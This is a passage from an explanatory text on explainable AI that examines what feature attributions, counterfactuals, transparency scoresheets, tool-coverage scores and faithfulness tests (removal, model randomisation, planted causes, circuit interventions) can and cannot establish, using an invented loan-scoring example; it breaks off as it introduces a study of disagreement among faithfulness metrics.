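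Now suppose that a user has only the attributions and must choose between two hypotheses, for example that raising an input raises the output or that it lowers it. Specificity is the probability that the user keeps the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that the user rejects it when the second is true. Both are worst-case figures, calculated for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

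specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A user who ignores the attributions and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for each, which already adds up to 1. The same limit applies to deciding whether the output reacts to the input at all.

For example, two models score applicants on the loan amount alone. The applicant asks for 20 thousand. In the baseline group, half ask for 10 thousand and half ask for 30 thousand.

| Loan amount (thousands) | Model A | Model B |
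|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 19 | 39 | 41 |
| 20 (the applicant) | 40 | 40 |
| 21 | 41 | 39 |
| 30 | 50 | 50 |

With only one input, completeness requires that input's attribution to equal the applicant's output minus the baseline average, which is 40 − 50 = −10 for both models. Yet asking for a thousand less lowers the score in model A and raises it in model B. The attribution can also change when the model's behavior near the applicant does not. If model A gave 30 points to everyone in the baseline, the attribution would be +10. The applicant wants to know how the model behaves nearby, but the attribution depends on how it behaves far away. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs, because the proof can use models in which only one input has any effect.

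Bilodeau and colleagues also found that attributions can fail outside the theorem's worst case, which matters because training may rarely produce such awkward models. They show that for a curve drawn at random from a family too simple for the theorem to apply, the sign of a complete and linear attribution gives the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time. They also trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets, and used attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes, did much better on some of the tabular datasets but no better on images.

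The theorem has exceptions besides linear models. A gradient gives the right answer for a sufficiently small change in any smooth model, though a refused applicant usually has a larger change in mind. Anyone who can run the model can also try changes directly. An applicant who asks about one particular change needs only one run, but a blind search takes many. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, when testing whether a reasonably smooth model reacts to a 5% change in ten inputs, roughly 20,000 runs would catch over 90% of the cases without a false alarm.

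The credit letters failed because SHAP and LIME do not account for which changes are possible or how large a change the person would need. The theorem has little bearing on logistic regression, which is close to linear, so it does not explain these failures.

Counterfactuals and anchors are not attributions, so the theorem does not apply to them. They have their own limits, which *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) works out for tabular data. The applicant could in principle list all the models the lender might be using, cross out those that would have given a different output, and then cross out those that would have given a different explanation. The explanation is informative if the second round narrows down what the model could do on a random sample of other cases.

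SHAP scores, anchors with exceptions and ordinary counterfactuals are all uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, but they become informative if the person knows that the tree is shallow. An anchor without exceptions is always informative. So is a counterfactual that is guaranteed to be the nearest one, because everything closer must have the original output. The software people use searches for a near counterfactual but doesn't guarantee that it is the nearest. Günther and colleagues extend their negative results to any finite number of explanations, which weakens the case for averaging SHAP scores to describe a whole model.

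Counterfactuals can still be useful despite this result, because the definition gives credit only for what an explanation reveals about other cases, and an applicant may care about just one. Someone willing to ask for exactly 10 thousand needs to know only that "If you ask for exactly 10 thousand, the lender will approve you." They can't safely infer that 9 thousand would also be approved, since the example of the applicant with the heavily used credit shows that such an extrapolation can fail.

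### Which inputs carry information about the outcome

Developers and scientists often look at attributions with another question in mind, namely which inputs carry information about the outcome. They ask it either to learn about the world or to catch a model that relies on an accidental clue. In a well-known case from 2019, a saliency map for a model that distinguished horses from cars highlighted a photographer's watermark. The watermark appeared more often with one class than the other, and people took the map as proof that the method had revealed the model's reliance on it.

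A model can have good reason to use an input that doesn't predict the outcome on its own. Suppose that recorded income is regular pay plus a one-off bonus, and that regular pay predicts repayment while the bonus is unrelated to both. The best model subtracts the bonus from recorded income to recover regular pay. Statisticians call an input used this way a suppressor. An applicant with an unusually large bonus gets a negative attribution for it, and a reader could easily conclude that people with large bonuses are bad borrowers. That conclusion is false, even though the attribution correctly shows that the model used the bonus.

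Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether attributions can tell informative inputs from uninformative ones. They took 4,800 pictures of cats and as many of dogs, and made three versions of the dataset:

- In the confounded version, a translucent watermark covered part of 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, so it was a clue to the answer.
- In the balanced version, half of the pictures of each animal had the watermark. It was no clue, but a network might still learn to subtract it from the picture, which would make it a suppressor.
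- The third version had no watermarks.

Image networks trained on confounded pictures, where a watermark was more common on one animal than the other, learned to use the watermark as a clue. Their accuracy, measured as the probability of ranking a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture, was 0.92 on similar pictures and fell to 0.79 on balanced pictures, where the watermark was equally common on both animals. Networks trained on balanced pictures stayed at about 0.89 on every kind of test picture.

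The researchers then applied five attribution methods to the same test pictures with and without the watermark: Deconvolution, Integrated Gradients, a version of SHAP for neural networks, and two variants of layer-wise relevance propagation, the method from the horse case. However the network had been trained, the watermark's area got about twice the average importance of the picture when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent. If attributions tracked information, the watermark should have scored much higher in the networks that had learned it as a clue. Depending on the method, the watermark's presence explained 45–67% of the variation in its importance, while whether it had been a clue or noise during training explained at most 3%.

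A simple edge detector, which uses no network, produced a similar pattern. The researchers also reversed the colour coding, giving dark pixels the high numbers instead of bright ones. The pictures looked the same and the networks performed just as well, but some methods now gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it. Clark and colleagues conclude that these methods mainly respond to whatever stands out in a picture. A second experiment, in which they made whole pictures lighter or darker, supported this conclusion for every method except Deconvolution.

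This is strong evidence that highlighting a watermark does not show that it is informative. It is weaker evidence that the maps misdescribe the networks, because networks trained without watermarks may still react to them, and did somewhat worse on pictures that had them. The researchers also discarded the sign of the attributions, which could hide the difference between using a watermark as a clue and subtracting it. They tested only one type of network, with the methods at their default settings.

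The drop from 0.92 to 0.79 had already revealed the clue. A developer who suspects a watermark can add it to some pictures, remove it from others and see whether the model's performance changes. To find out whether an input is informative by itself, the developer also has to test whether it is related to the outcome in the data, because examining the model alone can't show this.

### What attributions can answer

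Defenders of attributions can fairly reply that most of these failures come from asking too much of them. Attributions do show how the gap between the model's output for a case and its output for a stated reference divides among the inputs. In a model that adds up separate contributions from each input, the usual form of SHAP recovers each contribution exactly, relative to its average. A loan officer who wants to know why an applicant scored 20 points below the reference applicant gets a complete answer from the lender's attributions. The "principal reasons" in an American refusal letter may answer a question of this kind. Cheon and colleagues accept that attributions can reflect such reasons, but object to letters that people read as advice.

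When a model's inputs interact, the way a prediction is divided among them depends on a convention, such as SHAP's averaging of each input's contribution over all the orders in which inputs can be added. The result is still definite, but it answers a person's question only if they wanted that particular division, and few people outside the field would know whether they did.

Attributions can also suggest where to look next. Günther and colleagues consider them useful for debugging and exploring data, where a wrong hint does little harm because somebody will check it. For example, a developer who sees a high score for a postcode can treat it as a guess and test it by varying the postcode and watching the output.

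### A test for any question and output

An assessor can apply the following test without special software.

1. Write down the question together with what the person will do with the answer.
2. Turn the output into a full sentence that could be false. It should name the comparison, the amounts and the cases that it covers, for example: "Compared with an applicant who had one missed payment, your two missed payments cost you 10 points." Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, similarly proposes keeping a record of the source, assumptions and limits of each claim in an explanation.
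3. Try to think of two models that would both make the sentence true but would require different answers to the question. If there are two such models, the output does not answer the question.
4. If the output fails, choose a method that produces the right form of answer, or narrow the question and tell the person that it is narrower. If the question is about a specific change, rerun the model with that change.

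The third step applies the reasoning behind the impossibility theorem to a single case. It does not check whether the output is true.

| Question | Output | Could two models share the output but differ in the answer? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would asking for less help me? | Loan amount has an attribution of zero | Yes: one lender counts the loan amount and the other ignores it | Fails |
| What would get me approved? | A request for 10 thousand, with all else unchanged, would be approved | No | Passes |
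| Would 9 thousand be approved too? | The same counterfactual | Yes, unless the person knows that smaller requests never score lower | Fails |
| How does my 20-point gap from the reference applicant divide up? | Attributions of −10, −10 and zero | No, if the model adds up separate contributions | Passes |
| Is the watermark a clue to the animal? | A saliency map highlights the watermark | Yes: networks trained on confounded and balanced pictures give similar maps | Fails |

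## Scoring how many questions a tool answers

A company choosing an explainability tool can rarely test every candidate thoroughly, so it needs a quick way to compare what they offer. The simplest rating schemes sort tools into levels. More detailed ones record which questions a tool answers, and some turn that record into a percentage.

### Levels of transparency

In 2022 the IEEE, an engineering association, published a standard for the transparency of autonomous systems. The standard, often known by its draft name, P7001, has a separate scale for each of five groups: end users, the wider public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) summarises the levels for end users. The examples on the right apply them to the invented lender.

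| Level | What the user gets | At the lender |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No transparency | A bare refusal |
| 1 | General information on how the system works, including any data it uses | A leaflet about the scoring formula |
| 2 | The same information in interactive form | A help page that takes questions about the formula |
| 3 | Answers to "why?" about specific cases | The reason for this refusal |
| 4 | Answers to "what if?" | A calculator that shows the score for a different request |
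| 5 | Continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context | An adviser that adjusts its explanations to each applicant |

A buyer can easily write a level into a contract, but a single number poorly describes a lender that offers the calculator and gives no reasons. Even at level 4, an applicant who wants to know what would get them approved may have to try different amounts until the calculator shows a score of 50.

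The levels for end users also don't cover whether the reasons given are true. Winikoff and colleagues show this with a medical diagnosis system that the standard uses as an example. The standard's assessment of that system requires interactive general information and answers to "why?" and "what if?". It doesn't require a way to check that an explanation matches the system's actual reasons, or a way for a doctor to find out what would have led to a different recommendation.

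### A scoresheet without a total

Winikoff and colleagues instead propose a one-page "scoresheet" of tick-boxes and short answers that produces no total. The assessor first identifies the stakeholders, their goals and the risks, because how much information is adequate depends on who needs it. For example, someone with a robot helping at home needs to know less about how it works than the agency that certifies it.

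Suppose the lender publishes its formula and automatically sends each refused applicant the attributions and the counterfactual about the loan amount. An assessor acting for applicants might fill in the form like this:

| Part of the form | What it records | Entry for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Basic information | Access to the source code, training data, developers and trusted experts in the field | Formula available; training data not applicable; no access to people |
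| Veracity | How reliably explanations match the system's reasoning (low or high), and what ensures this | High: the lender computes them from the formula |
| Global explanations | Whether users can learn how the system works, and how well | How: yes. How well: no |
| Features of local explanations | Whether they are customised or interactive, and whether they indicate confidence and how far they generalise | None, unless the letter states when the advice stops holding |
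| Concepts | What the explanations refer to, such as examples, input features, beliefs, goals, actions or values | Input features |
| Explanation types | Which questions about the past, the future and hypothetical cases the system answers | "Why?" and "How to be that?" |
| Automation | Whether explanations are automatic, partly automatic or manual | Fully automatic |

The form has boxes for eleven types of question. Four are about the past: whether something happened, why it happened, why it didn't, and why one thing happened rather than another. Four more are the same questions about the future, since a robot that plans ahead can explain its planned actions. The last three are the hypothetical questions from the XAI Question Bank.

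A separate checklist lists what the two entries on global explanations should contain. "How it works" should cover the system's structure and process, and "How well it works" should cover its performance, risks and limitations, for example that a loan model is suitable only for salaried applicants. If the system uses training data, the checklist also includes where the data came from and how the developers prepared it.

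Winikoff and colleagues, so far the form's only users, applied it to six systems.

| System | What it explains | Why the explanations may be reliable | How users get them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, recommending activities in Wellington | Many types of question | No known safeguards | Automatically |
| A generator of medical PET images | How it works and how well; for single images, only a confidence value | Not applicable | Not applicable |
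| A planner for a service robot that fetches coffee | A broad range of questions about its actions | They come from the planner's own log | Developers write them by hand |
| A simulation of search-and-rescue drones | A range of questions about their behaviour | They come from the system's logs | Automatically |
| A method for explaining groups of learning agents | Overall behaviour, and what the agents are likely to do under given conditions | They come from the module that produces the behaviour | Automatically |
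| A taxi scheduler that combines planning and learning | The planning part; its deep-learning part has no explanations | High for the planning part | By hand |

ChatGPT and the robot planner have opposite strengths. ChatGPT answered more kinds of question than Winikoff and colleagues had expected, but they found no information on any measures to ensure that the reasons it states are its real ones. The planner records what it did and why, so its reasons are dependable, but a developer has to turn the record into an explanation. A count of question types would not show this difference, which the form records under veracity and automation.

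The transcripts also show that a tick under "Why not?" can hide whether a reply addresses the question. When the researchers asked ChatGPT why it had left Kafe Eis, a Wellington ice-cream café, out of its itinerary, it gave four reasons to visit the café and never explained the omission. When they asked why a later one-day itinerary left out a wine region, it cited the distance and the lack of time, which at least has the form of an answer.

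### A tick or cross for each of 112 questions

In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) gave 23 software products a tick or a cross on each of 112 questions. Fourteen of the products are explainability tools (ten open-source, four commercial). The other nine are AutoML tools (five open-source, four commercial), which choose, train and tune a model with little human help.

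The bank covers the whole process of building a model, divided into six components. The last is an "agent", a proposed assistant built on a language model that would combine information from the other five and suggest improvements.

| Component | Questions | Share of the bank | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 21 | 19% | Commercial tools generally do better than open-source ones |
| Analysis set-up | 11 | 10% | No explainability tool answers any; the two best AutoML tools answer 7 |
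| Model output | 17 | 15% | The main strength of open-source explainability tools |
| Model quality | 17 | 15% | Often weak in open-source explainability tools, though Microsoft's offers error analysis and fairness checks |
| Learning process | 19 | 17% | AutoML tools generally reveal little about it |
| Agent | 27 | 24% | No tool answers any |

A tool that answered every question about the model's output would still score only 15% on the whole bank. Paterakis and colleagues accept that explainability tools are not designed to explain the analysis set-up or the learning process. The tools therefore score low mostly because they don't cover the whole process, which few were designed to do.

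Much of the bank comes from research literature and the reports that existing software produces, so it has the same weakness as the original XAI Question Bank. "What does the calibration curve look like?" is a question for someone who already knows that calibration curves compare predicted probabilities with actual frequencies. The bank marks each question as useful to data scientists, data analysts, domain experts or all three. Only 24 of the 112 questions, including those marked for all three, are for domain experts, such as doctors, who know their field but not machine learning. Yet the paper criticises existing tools for favouring specialists. The bank has no user type for people subject to a model's decisions, such as refused applicants.

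There is a similar gap in the analysis set-up, the stage at which somebody defines the problem and chooses how to measure success. No product answers four of the eleven questions: what output to expect from the model, how the validation procedure works visually, whether the chosen performance measure fits the business's goals, and what would count as success. Three of these are meant for domain experts alone and the other for everyone. The question bank lists plain text as the method for answering the question about expected output. A paragraph of documentation would answer it, so the lack of an answer doesn't indicate a hard research problem.

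### The best tool in each class

Paterakis and colleagues summarised the results by plotting the best score for each component within each of the four classes of software. This is generous to existing software. On the set-up questions, AutoGluon, an open-source AutoML tool, has six ticks out of eleven, while the other four tools in its class have none. The best score for the class is therefore 55%, but the average is 11%.

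Choosing the best score suits Paterakis and colleagues' argument, because if even the best tool in each class has low coverage, all the tools do. But it doesn't help a buyer choose a product, because the best scores on different components can come from different products that can't be installed as one.

The same chart includes the system that Paterakis and colleagues propose, which they had neither built nor tested with users. Its score isn't comparable with those of existing products, because it is based on what the designers intend the system to do, while the products' scores are based on features that people can use now.

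The question bank also favours the proposed AI assistant, because the suggested method for all 27 agent questions is an explanation from that kind of assistant. Many of these questions ask for advice, such as how to fix missing data, rather than an explanation of a model. An existing product that answered every other question would score only 85 out of 112, or 76%.

### How the percentage depends on the counting

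Coverage is a weighted average. If question i has weight wᵢ, and aᵢ is 1 for an answer, 0 for no answer and something in between for a partial one, then

coverage = (w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

A published percentage usually gives every question the same weight and counts each one as either answered or unanswered. Other scoring choices can be just as reasonable and can reverse a ranking. Suppose tool A answers 12 of the bank's output questions, 8 fully and 4 partly, and tool B answers 14 of its data questions, 4 fully and 10 partly. Neither tool answers any other questions.

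| Way of counting | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| All 112 questions, with partial answers counted in full | 10.7% | 12.5% |
| The same, without the 27 agent questions | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| Average of the six components' percentages | 11.8% | 11.1% |
| All 112 questions, with partial answers counted as half | 8.9% | 8.0% |
| All 112 questions, with full answers only | 7.1% | 3.6% |
| The 17 output questions only, with partial answers counted in full | 70.6% | 0.0% |

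Tool B leads in the first two rows and tool A in the others, though the tools are the same in every row. Averaging the components helps tool A because there are fewer output questions than data questions, so each output question counts for more.

Partial answers are hard to avoid with this bank because some entries contain more than one question. One entry covers both which steps the analysis will include and why. A tool that lists the steps without giving reasons has answered half of it, but the assessor must choose a tick or a cross. Other entries overlap. For example, the bank has separate questions about how the values of an input are distributed and whether there are outliers, but a single histogram can answer both.

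A score can also weight each type of question by how often people ask it. If the lender records 100 questions from refused applicants, 60 might be about what would get them approved, 25 about why the lender refused them, and 15 about who can overturn the decision. A tool that produces only counterfactuals would then cover one of the three types, or 33%, but 60% of the questions. A tool that produces only attributions would also cover 33% of the types, but at most 25% of the questions. Neither tool identifies who can overturn the decision.

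### Scoring a text automatically

Counting the questions a tool answers requires someone to judge whether it answers each one. Sovrano and Vitali (2023), in *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI*, try to automate this judgement for written information. They start from the philosopher Peter Achinstein's theory that explaining something means answering questions about it. Their "degree of explainability" estimates how much information a text gives in answer to basic questions such as what, why, how, who and when.

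The method splits the text into small pieces of information and identifies the topics that need explaining, such as the applicant's income. A language model then rates from 0 to 1 how pertinent each piece is to each basic question about each topic. For a basic question q, the degree of explainability is

DoX(q) = (1 / number of topics) × the sum, over all topics, of the pertinence ratings for q that reach a set threshold

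Suppose a letter covers two topics, income and missed payments, and the threshold is 0.5. For "why?", two pieces about income get ratings of 0.8 and 0.6, and one about missed payments gets 0.4. Only the two income ratings are above the threshold, so the score for "why?" is (0.8 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.7. Averaging the scores for the basic questions gives a single figure.

Sovrano and Vitali evaluated the measure on a healthcare system and a financial one, in experiments and user studies with more than 190 participants. The results were statistically significant and matched how they expected the measure to behave. This is some evidence that the measure tracks how much explanatory information a text contains.

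But a pertinent statement can be false. If the lender's letter wrongly gave a short employment history as the reason, that sentence would still be pertinent to "Why did you refuse me?" and could raise the score. Because the ratings are added together, a longer text can also score higher just by containing more relevant material. The basic questions are the same for everybody, so a letter could get a high overall score without giving an applicant the one figure they need.

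### What a tick establishes

A tick in a coverage table usually means that a product has a feature intended to answer the question. In *Can Explainable AI Explain Unfairness?*, Alikhademi, Drobina and Richardson (2021) rated four ways of explaining models on nine criteria related to fairness. They gave a plus for each criterion on which a method had at least one relevant feature, and they point out that a plus does not rate how well the feature works. IBM's AI Explainability 360 toolkit received six pluses, LIME three, and the built-in explanations of logistic regression and random forest models two each.

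Their own examples show that two methods can earn the same mark with very different answers. They trained models on COMPAS, a dataset about defendants and their predicted risk of reoffending. The weights in the logistic regression showed that being under 25 and being African American pushed people most strongly towards a "high risk" label. The random forest's importance scores only ranked the inputs. Both received a plus for identifying influential inputs, but only the logistic regression could show a defendant whether their age had raised or lowered their predicted risk.

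The 112-question bank includes a similar question about which inputs influenced a prediction and by how much. It lists both LIME and SHAP as suitable methods, so a product could get the same tick for using either. But in Cheon and colleagues' tests on credit refusals, the two methods often differed in whether they identified an input that could reverse the decision.

Paterakis and colleagues report that their study analysed no datasets and involved no code, so they can't have based their ticks on running the 23 products on a common problem and checking the answers. The ticks are evidence of what the products offer, but they don't support the answers the products give.

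A cross may be out of date, since the study cites several product websites as they stood in December 2024. It can also mean only that the product has no built-in feature for the question, and users may still be able to answer it another way, such as by rerunning the model.

### Coverage as a first screen

Despite these problems, coverage scores take little effort to produce and can save a buyer from testing products that cannot help. For example, if a tool has no method for finding changes that would reverse a decision, there is no point in recruiting refused applicants to test whether its advice is useful.

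For a buyer, the individual rows matter more than the total. It can pick the few questions essential to its stakeholders and look for a tick on each. The lender's applicants most need to know what would get them approved, which corresponds to "What small, plausible changes to an instance would lead to a different prediction?" in the question bank. Of the four commercial AutoML products, DataRobot and JADBio have a tick for this question, while Driverless AI and SageMaker Autopilot have a cross. The lender could start with the first two, after checking whether the others have since added the feature.

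The choice might be different if based on the total score, because a product can make up for lacking the essential feature with a dozen charts about its training data. A vendor that knows buyers look at the total also has a reason to add whatever features earn ticks with the least effort. Reporting the essential questions separately removes much of that incentive.

JADBio also ties with SageMaker Autopilot for the most ticks on the analysis set-up. Three of the coverage study's five authors work at the company that makes JADBio. Before relying on either shortlisted product, the lender should take some refused applications, make the changes the product recommends and run the model again.

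## Testing whether the answer is true of the model

Anyone who can run the model can check a counterfactual by making the change it describes and looking at the new output. An attribution is harder to check because it doesn't predict the output of any particular run. A researcher first has to decide what the scores imply about the model's behaviour, then look for cases where the model behaves differently. Researchers have decided this in different ways, so there are many tests of faithfulness.

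### Removing the inputs called important

The most common tests take away the inputs that an explanation calls important and measure how much the output changes. Most models can't run with an input missing, so the tester usually substitutes a neutral value, such as the average. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give formulas for two widely used versions. If s is the model's score for the output in question, x is the whole input and R is the set of inputs that the explanation names, then

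comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the inputs that mattered should weaken the output. Sufficiency, despite its name, should be low, because the output should stay nearly as strong when only those inputs remain.

For the invented lender's refusal, let s be the number of points by which the applicant falls short of 50. Here s is 10. If the letter gives a short employment history as the reason, replacing that history with the reference applicant's leaves s at 10, so comprehensiveness is zero and the explanation fails. If the letter gives missed payments as the reason, replacing the applicant's two missed payments with the reference applicant's one reduces s to zero, so comprehensiveness is 10.

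In a formula that simply adds up its inputs, the two measures always rank explanations in the same order. They can disagree when inputs interact. Shanklin and colleagues describe a credit model in which a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 to the score for refusal, but only when both are present. A past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever the other inputs are. An applicant with all four problems scores 9.5. Applying the formulas to two possible letters gives opposite rankings:

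| Reasons in the letter | Score without them | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Score with them alone | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries | 4 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Short history and delinquency | 2.5 | 7 | 3 | 6.5 |

A joint effect of two features is lost entirely if either one is removed or if only one is kept. A SHAP-style attribution splits the effect equally, giving each feature 2 points, so a letter with room for two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries. The applicant would then have no reason to check the figure for credit use, even if it were wrong and correcting it would lower the score by 4 points.

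Another measure, infidelity, treats attribution scores as predictions. The tester alters the input many times, multiplies each input's score by the size of its change, adds up the results and compares the total with the actual change in output:

infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)²

If the lender's applicant asks for 10 thousand less, their score rises by 10. The weights in the lender's formula (0.5, −10 and −1) predict this exactly, so the error is zero. The attributions (−10, −10 and zero) predict no change, so the squared error is 100. These attributions correctly divide the gap between the applicant and the reference applicant, but they fail here because infidelity tests them as rates of change.

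Removal can also produce inputs unlike anything in the model's training data. Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) point out in *DocXEval* that the output may then change because the input is strange rather than because information is missing. For example, a model trained on real borrowers might respond unpredictably to an applicant with no income and a large mortgage request. Saifullah and colleagues work with models that read scanned documents. To find substitutes that disturb these models as little as possible, they randomly replaced between 10% and 80% of each document's words and image regions and measured the models' performance with each combination of substitutes.

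ROAR, a 2019 benchmark, deals with strange inputs by also removing the supposedly important features from the training data and retraining the model. According to *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026), many popular attribution methods did no better than random scores on ROAR, and the ranking of methods varied with the dataset. But retraining produces a new model, which may have learned to get the same information from other features, so its performance is indirect evidence about the original.

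Some methods also have an advantage on removal tests because of how they work. Occlusion scores parts of the input by covering them up and recording how the output changes, which is almost the same operation as a removal test. It was the most faithful of the 13 methods in DocXEval and may deserve that result, but removal tests alone can't show that it does. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) presents a method that directly optimises two removal scores, which measure how fast the output falls as important inputs are removed and how fast it recovers as they are restored. A high score on those measures mainly shows that the optimisation worked. The paper's evaluation therefore uses two ways of altering the inputs, measures how much the choice between them affects the scores, and adds other checks, including one that randomises the model.

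### Randomising the model

An explanation of what a model has learned ought to change if the model forgets it. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) turned this idea into a test:

1. Produce a saliency map for a trained network.
2. Replace the network's weights with random values, either in one layer or in progressively more of them.
3. Produce the map again and compare the two.

In one version of the test, researchers train a second network on the same pictures with random labels. If the two networks' maps look alike, the maps can't be showing what the first network learned. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the methods in the 2018 study fully passed. For most of the others, the map of a handwritten zero looked very similar whether the network had learned from real labels or random ones. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024)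 names guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM among the methods that failed.

These failures may be due as much to the pictures as to the methods. When a picture shows only a handwritten digit on an empty background, a map has little else to highlight. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing several objects and trained different networks to recognise different ones. Guided backpropagation now passed, because its maps highlighted the object each network had learned to recognise and looked different from the maps of a random network. The result also depends on how the maps are compared, since some numerical measures in the 2018 study distinguished maps that looked nearly identical.

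Passing is weak evidence that a method's answer is true of the model. A method that printed the network's weights in the wrong order would pass, since its output would change with the weights.

Randomisation is more informative as a baseline for other tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that attributions, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The paper compares this to the experiment it is named after, in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions.

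Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, applied this idea to sparse autoencoders for language models. They trained ordinary autoencoders and versions in which one component stayed at or near its random starting values. The partly random versions did about as well as the ordinary ones on three standard measures: how easily their features could be interpreted (0.87 against 0.90), how well single features matched known concepts (0.69 against 0.72), and how precisely they could be used to edit the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). Good scores on these measures therefore don't establish that an autoencoder has found the features that the model uses. The ordinary autoencoders may still have learned something real, and the partly random ones did learn in their other components.

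### Planting a known cause

Faithfulness is hard to test because researchers usually don't know the model's real reasons, but they can build cases in which they do. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places geometric shapes on crowded pages from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The background carries no information about the shape, so a correct saliency map should highlight only the shape. The software package *xaitimesynth* (2026) adds a short, distinctive pattern to a longer signal and records its position. A method fails if its highest scores fall outside the planted region.

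Such a failure counts against the method only if the model uses the planted cause. A network might recognise triangles by one corner, and a map that highlighted just that corner would be faithful but score badly. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) therefore distinguishes the inputs that determine the right answer in the data from those that influence the model's prediction, and defines faithfulness by the latter. *XAI-Units* (2025) goes further and pairs artificial data with handmade models. The invented lender is one such model. Its formula doesn't contain employment history, so any method that gives it a large score is wrong. Handmade models are much simpler than the networks that people want explained, and a method that passes on them can still fail on those networks.

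Tests with a known answer can expose errors that other measures miss. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) cites experiments on methods that explain a model by imitating it, in which closely matching the model's predictions did not guarantee a correct explanation. Some attribution methods overlooked relevant inputs or gave them the wrong weights, and methods that produce rules missed relevant inputs as the number of inputs grew.

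Korznikov and colleagues found a similar gap in sparse autoencoders. They generated artificial network activity from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four autoencoder designs on it. When some features were much more common than others, as in real language models, every design reproduced 71% of the variation in the activity, but three found only 7–9% of the features and the best found 43%. Almost all the features they found were the most common ones. When every feature was equally common, the best design found 99.9% of them and the others found almost none.

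### Intervening on internal parts

Removal tests change a network's input, but researchers who explain the network by its internal computation change the signals inside it. To test whether a circuit does its supposed job, they leave it running and replace the signals from the rest of the network with zeros, averages or signals from another prompt. The output should stay much the same unless the circuit leaves out something important.

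The replacement signals may also disturb the circuit. Geng, Zhang and colleagues call this context distortion. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026), they tested whether it leads researchers to choose the wrong circuit. They compared pairs of equal-sized circuits from four language-model tasks, checking whether the circuit with the better faithfulness score also reproduced the model's answers better on new prompts. Among circuits found by four automatic search methods, the better-scoring circuit did worse on new prompts in 13.2–24.4% of pairs, even when the replacement signals came from real prompts.

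In a task where the model completes a range of years, Geng and colleagues made alternative circuits by swapping parts of a published one. The score was higher for the worse circuit in 4.4% of pairs when the replacement signals came from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they were zeros. Restoring some of the intact model's signals reversed 96 of the 100 persistent errors they tested, which is good evidence that the altered surroundings contribute to the problem. The size of the problem is less certain, because they also used replacement signals to judge which circuit was better. Choosing the wrong one of these edited circuits lowered performance by only 1 to 4 percentage points on average with signals from other prompts, but by about 25 points on two of the tasks with zeros.

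Interventions can also test attributions. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) strengthened or weakened 116 internal features of a language model and compared the effects with the features' SHAP scores. For a linear classifier, SHAP's importance ranking correlated at 0.256 with the measured effects. For the direction of the effects, the correlation was −0.054, indistinguishable from zero. This fits the impossibility theorem, which suggests that attributions are a poor guide to direction. The result also depended on the intervention, since changing the features only at the last word of the text gave higher correlations for importance than changing them throughout.

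### Comparing paired cases

Winikoff and colleagues propose a test that requires only running the system and getting explanations from it. The tester looks for two cases, A and B, that get different outputs, and requests an explanation of A's output. If the explanation cites only features that B shares, it can't account for the difference.

The lender's refused applicant and the approved colleague are such a pair, since they differ only in missed payments. If the applicant's letter gives only the reason "because your income is 60 thousand", the explanation fails, because the colleague has the same income and was approved.

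The letter is true but incomplete. Income did matter, since the applicant would have been approved with an income of 80 thousand. A false explanation can also pass the test by chance. If the letter had given employment history as the reason and the colleague happened to have a longer one, the test would not have detected the error. The tester can prevent this by choosing pairs that differ in only one input. If the decisions also differ, an explanation that doesn't mention that input has left out something that can decide the outcome.

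*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) uses comparable checks for attributions. For example, changing the input with the highest attribution should move the output more than changing the input with the lowest attribution by the same amount. Equal changes are easy to define for brightness in a picture, but harder to define for income and missed payments. The lender's two inputs have equal attributions, yet one missed payment takes away as many points as 20 thousand of income adds.

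### When tests and methods disagree

With so many tests, a researcher could pick one that favours a particular method. Klein, Lüth and colleagues measured how serious this risk was in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024). They used 17 methods and 20 metrics of faithfulness, stability and simplicity. They applied these to images, 3D scans and point clouds, in 7,560 combinations. For each method, they tested whether the faithfulness metrics agreed on the method's rank more closely than random rankings would.

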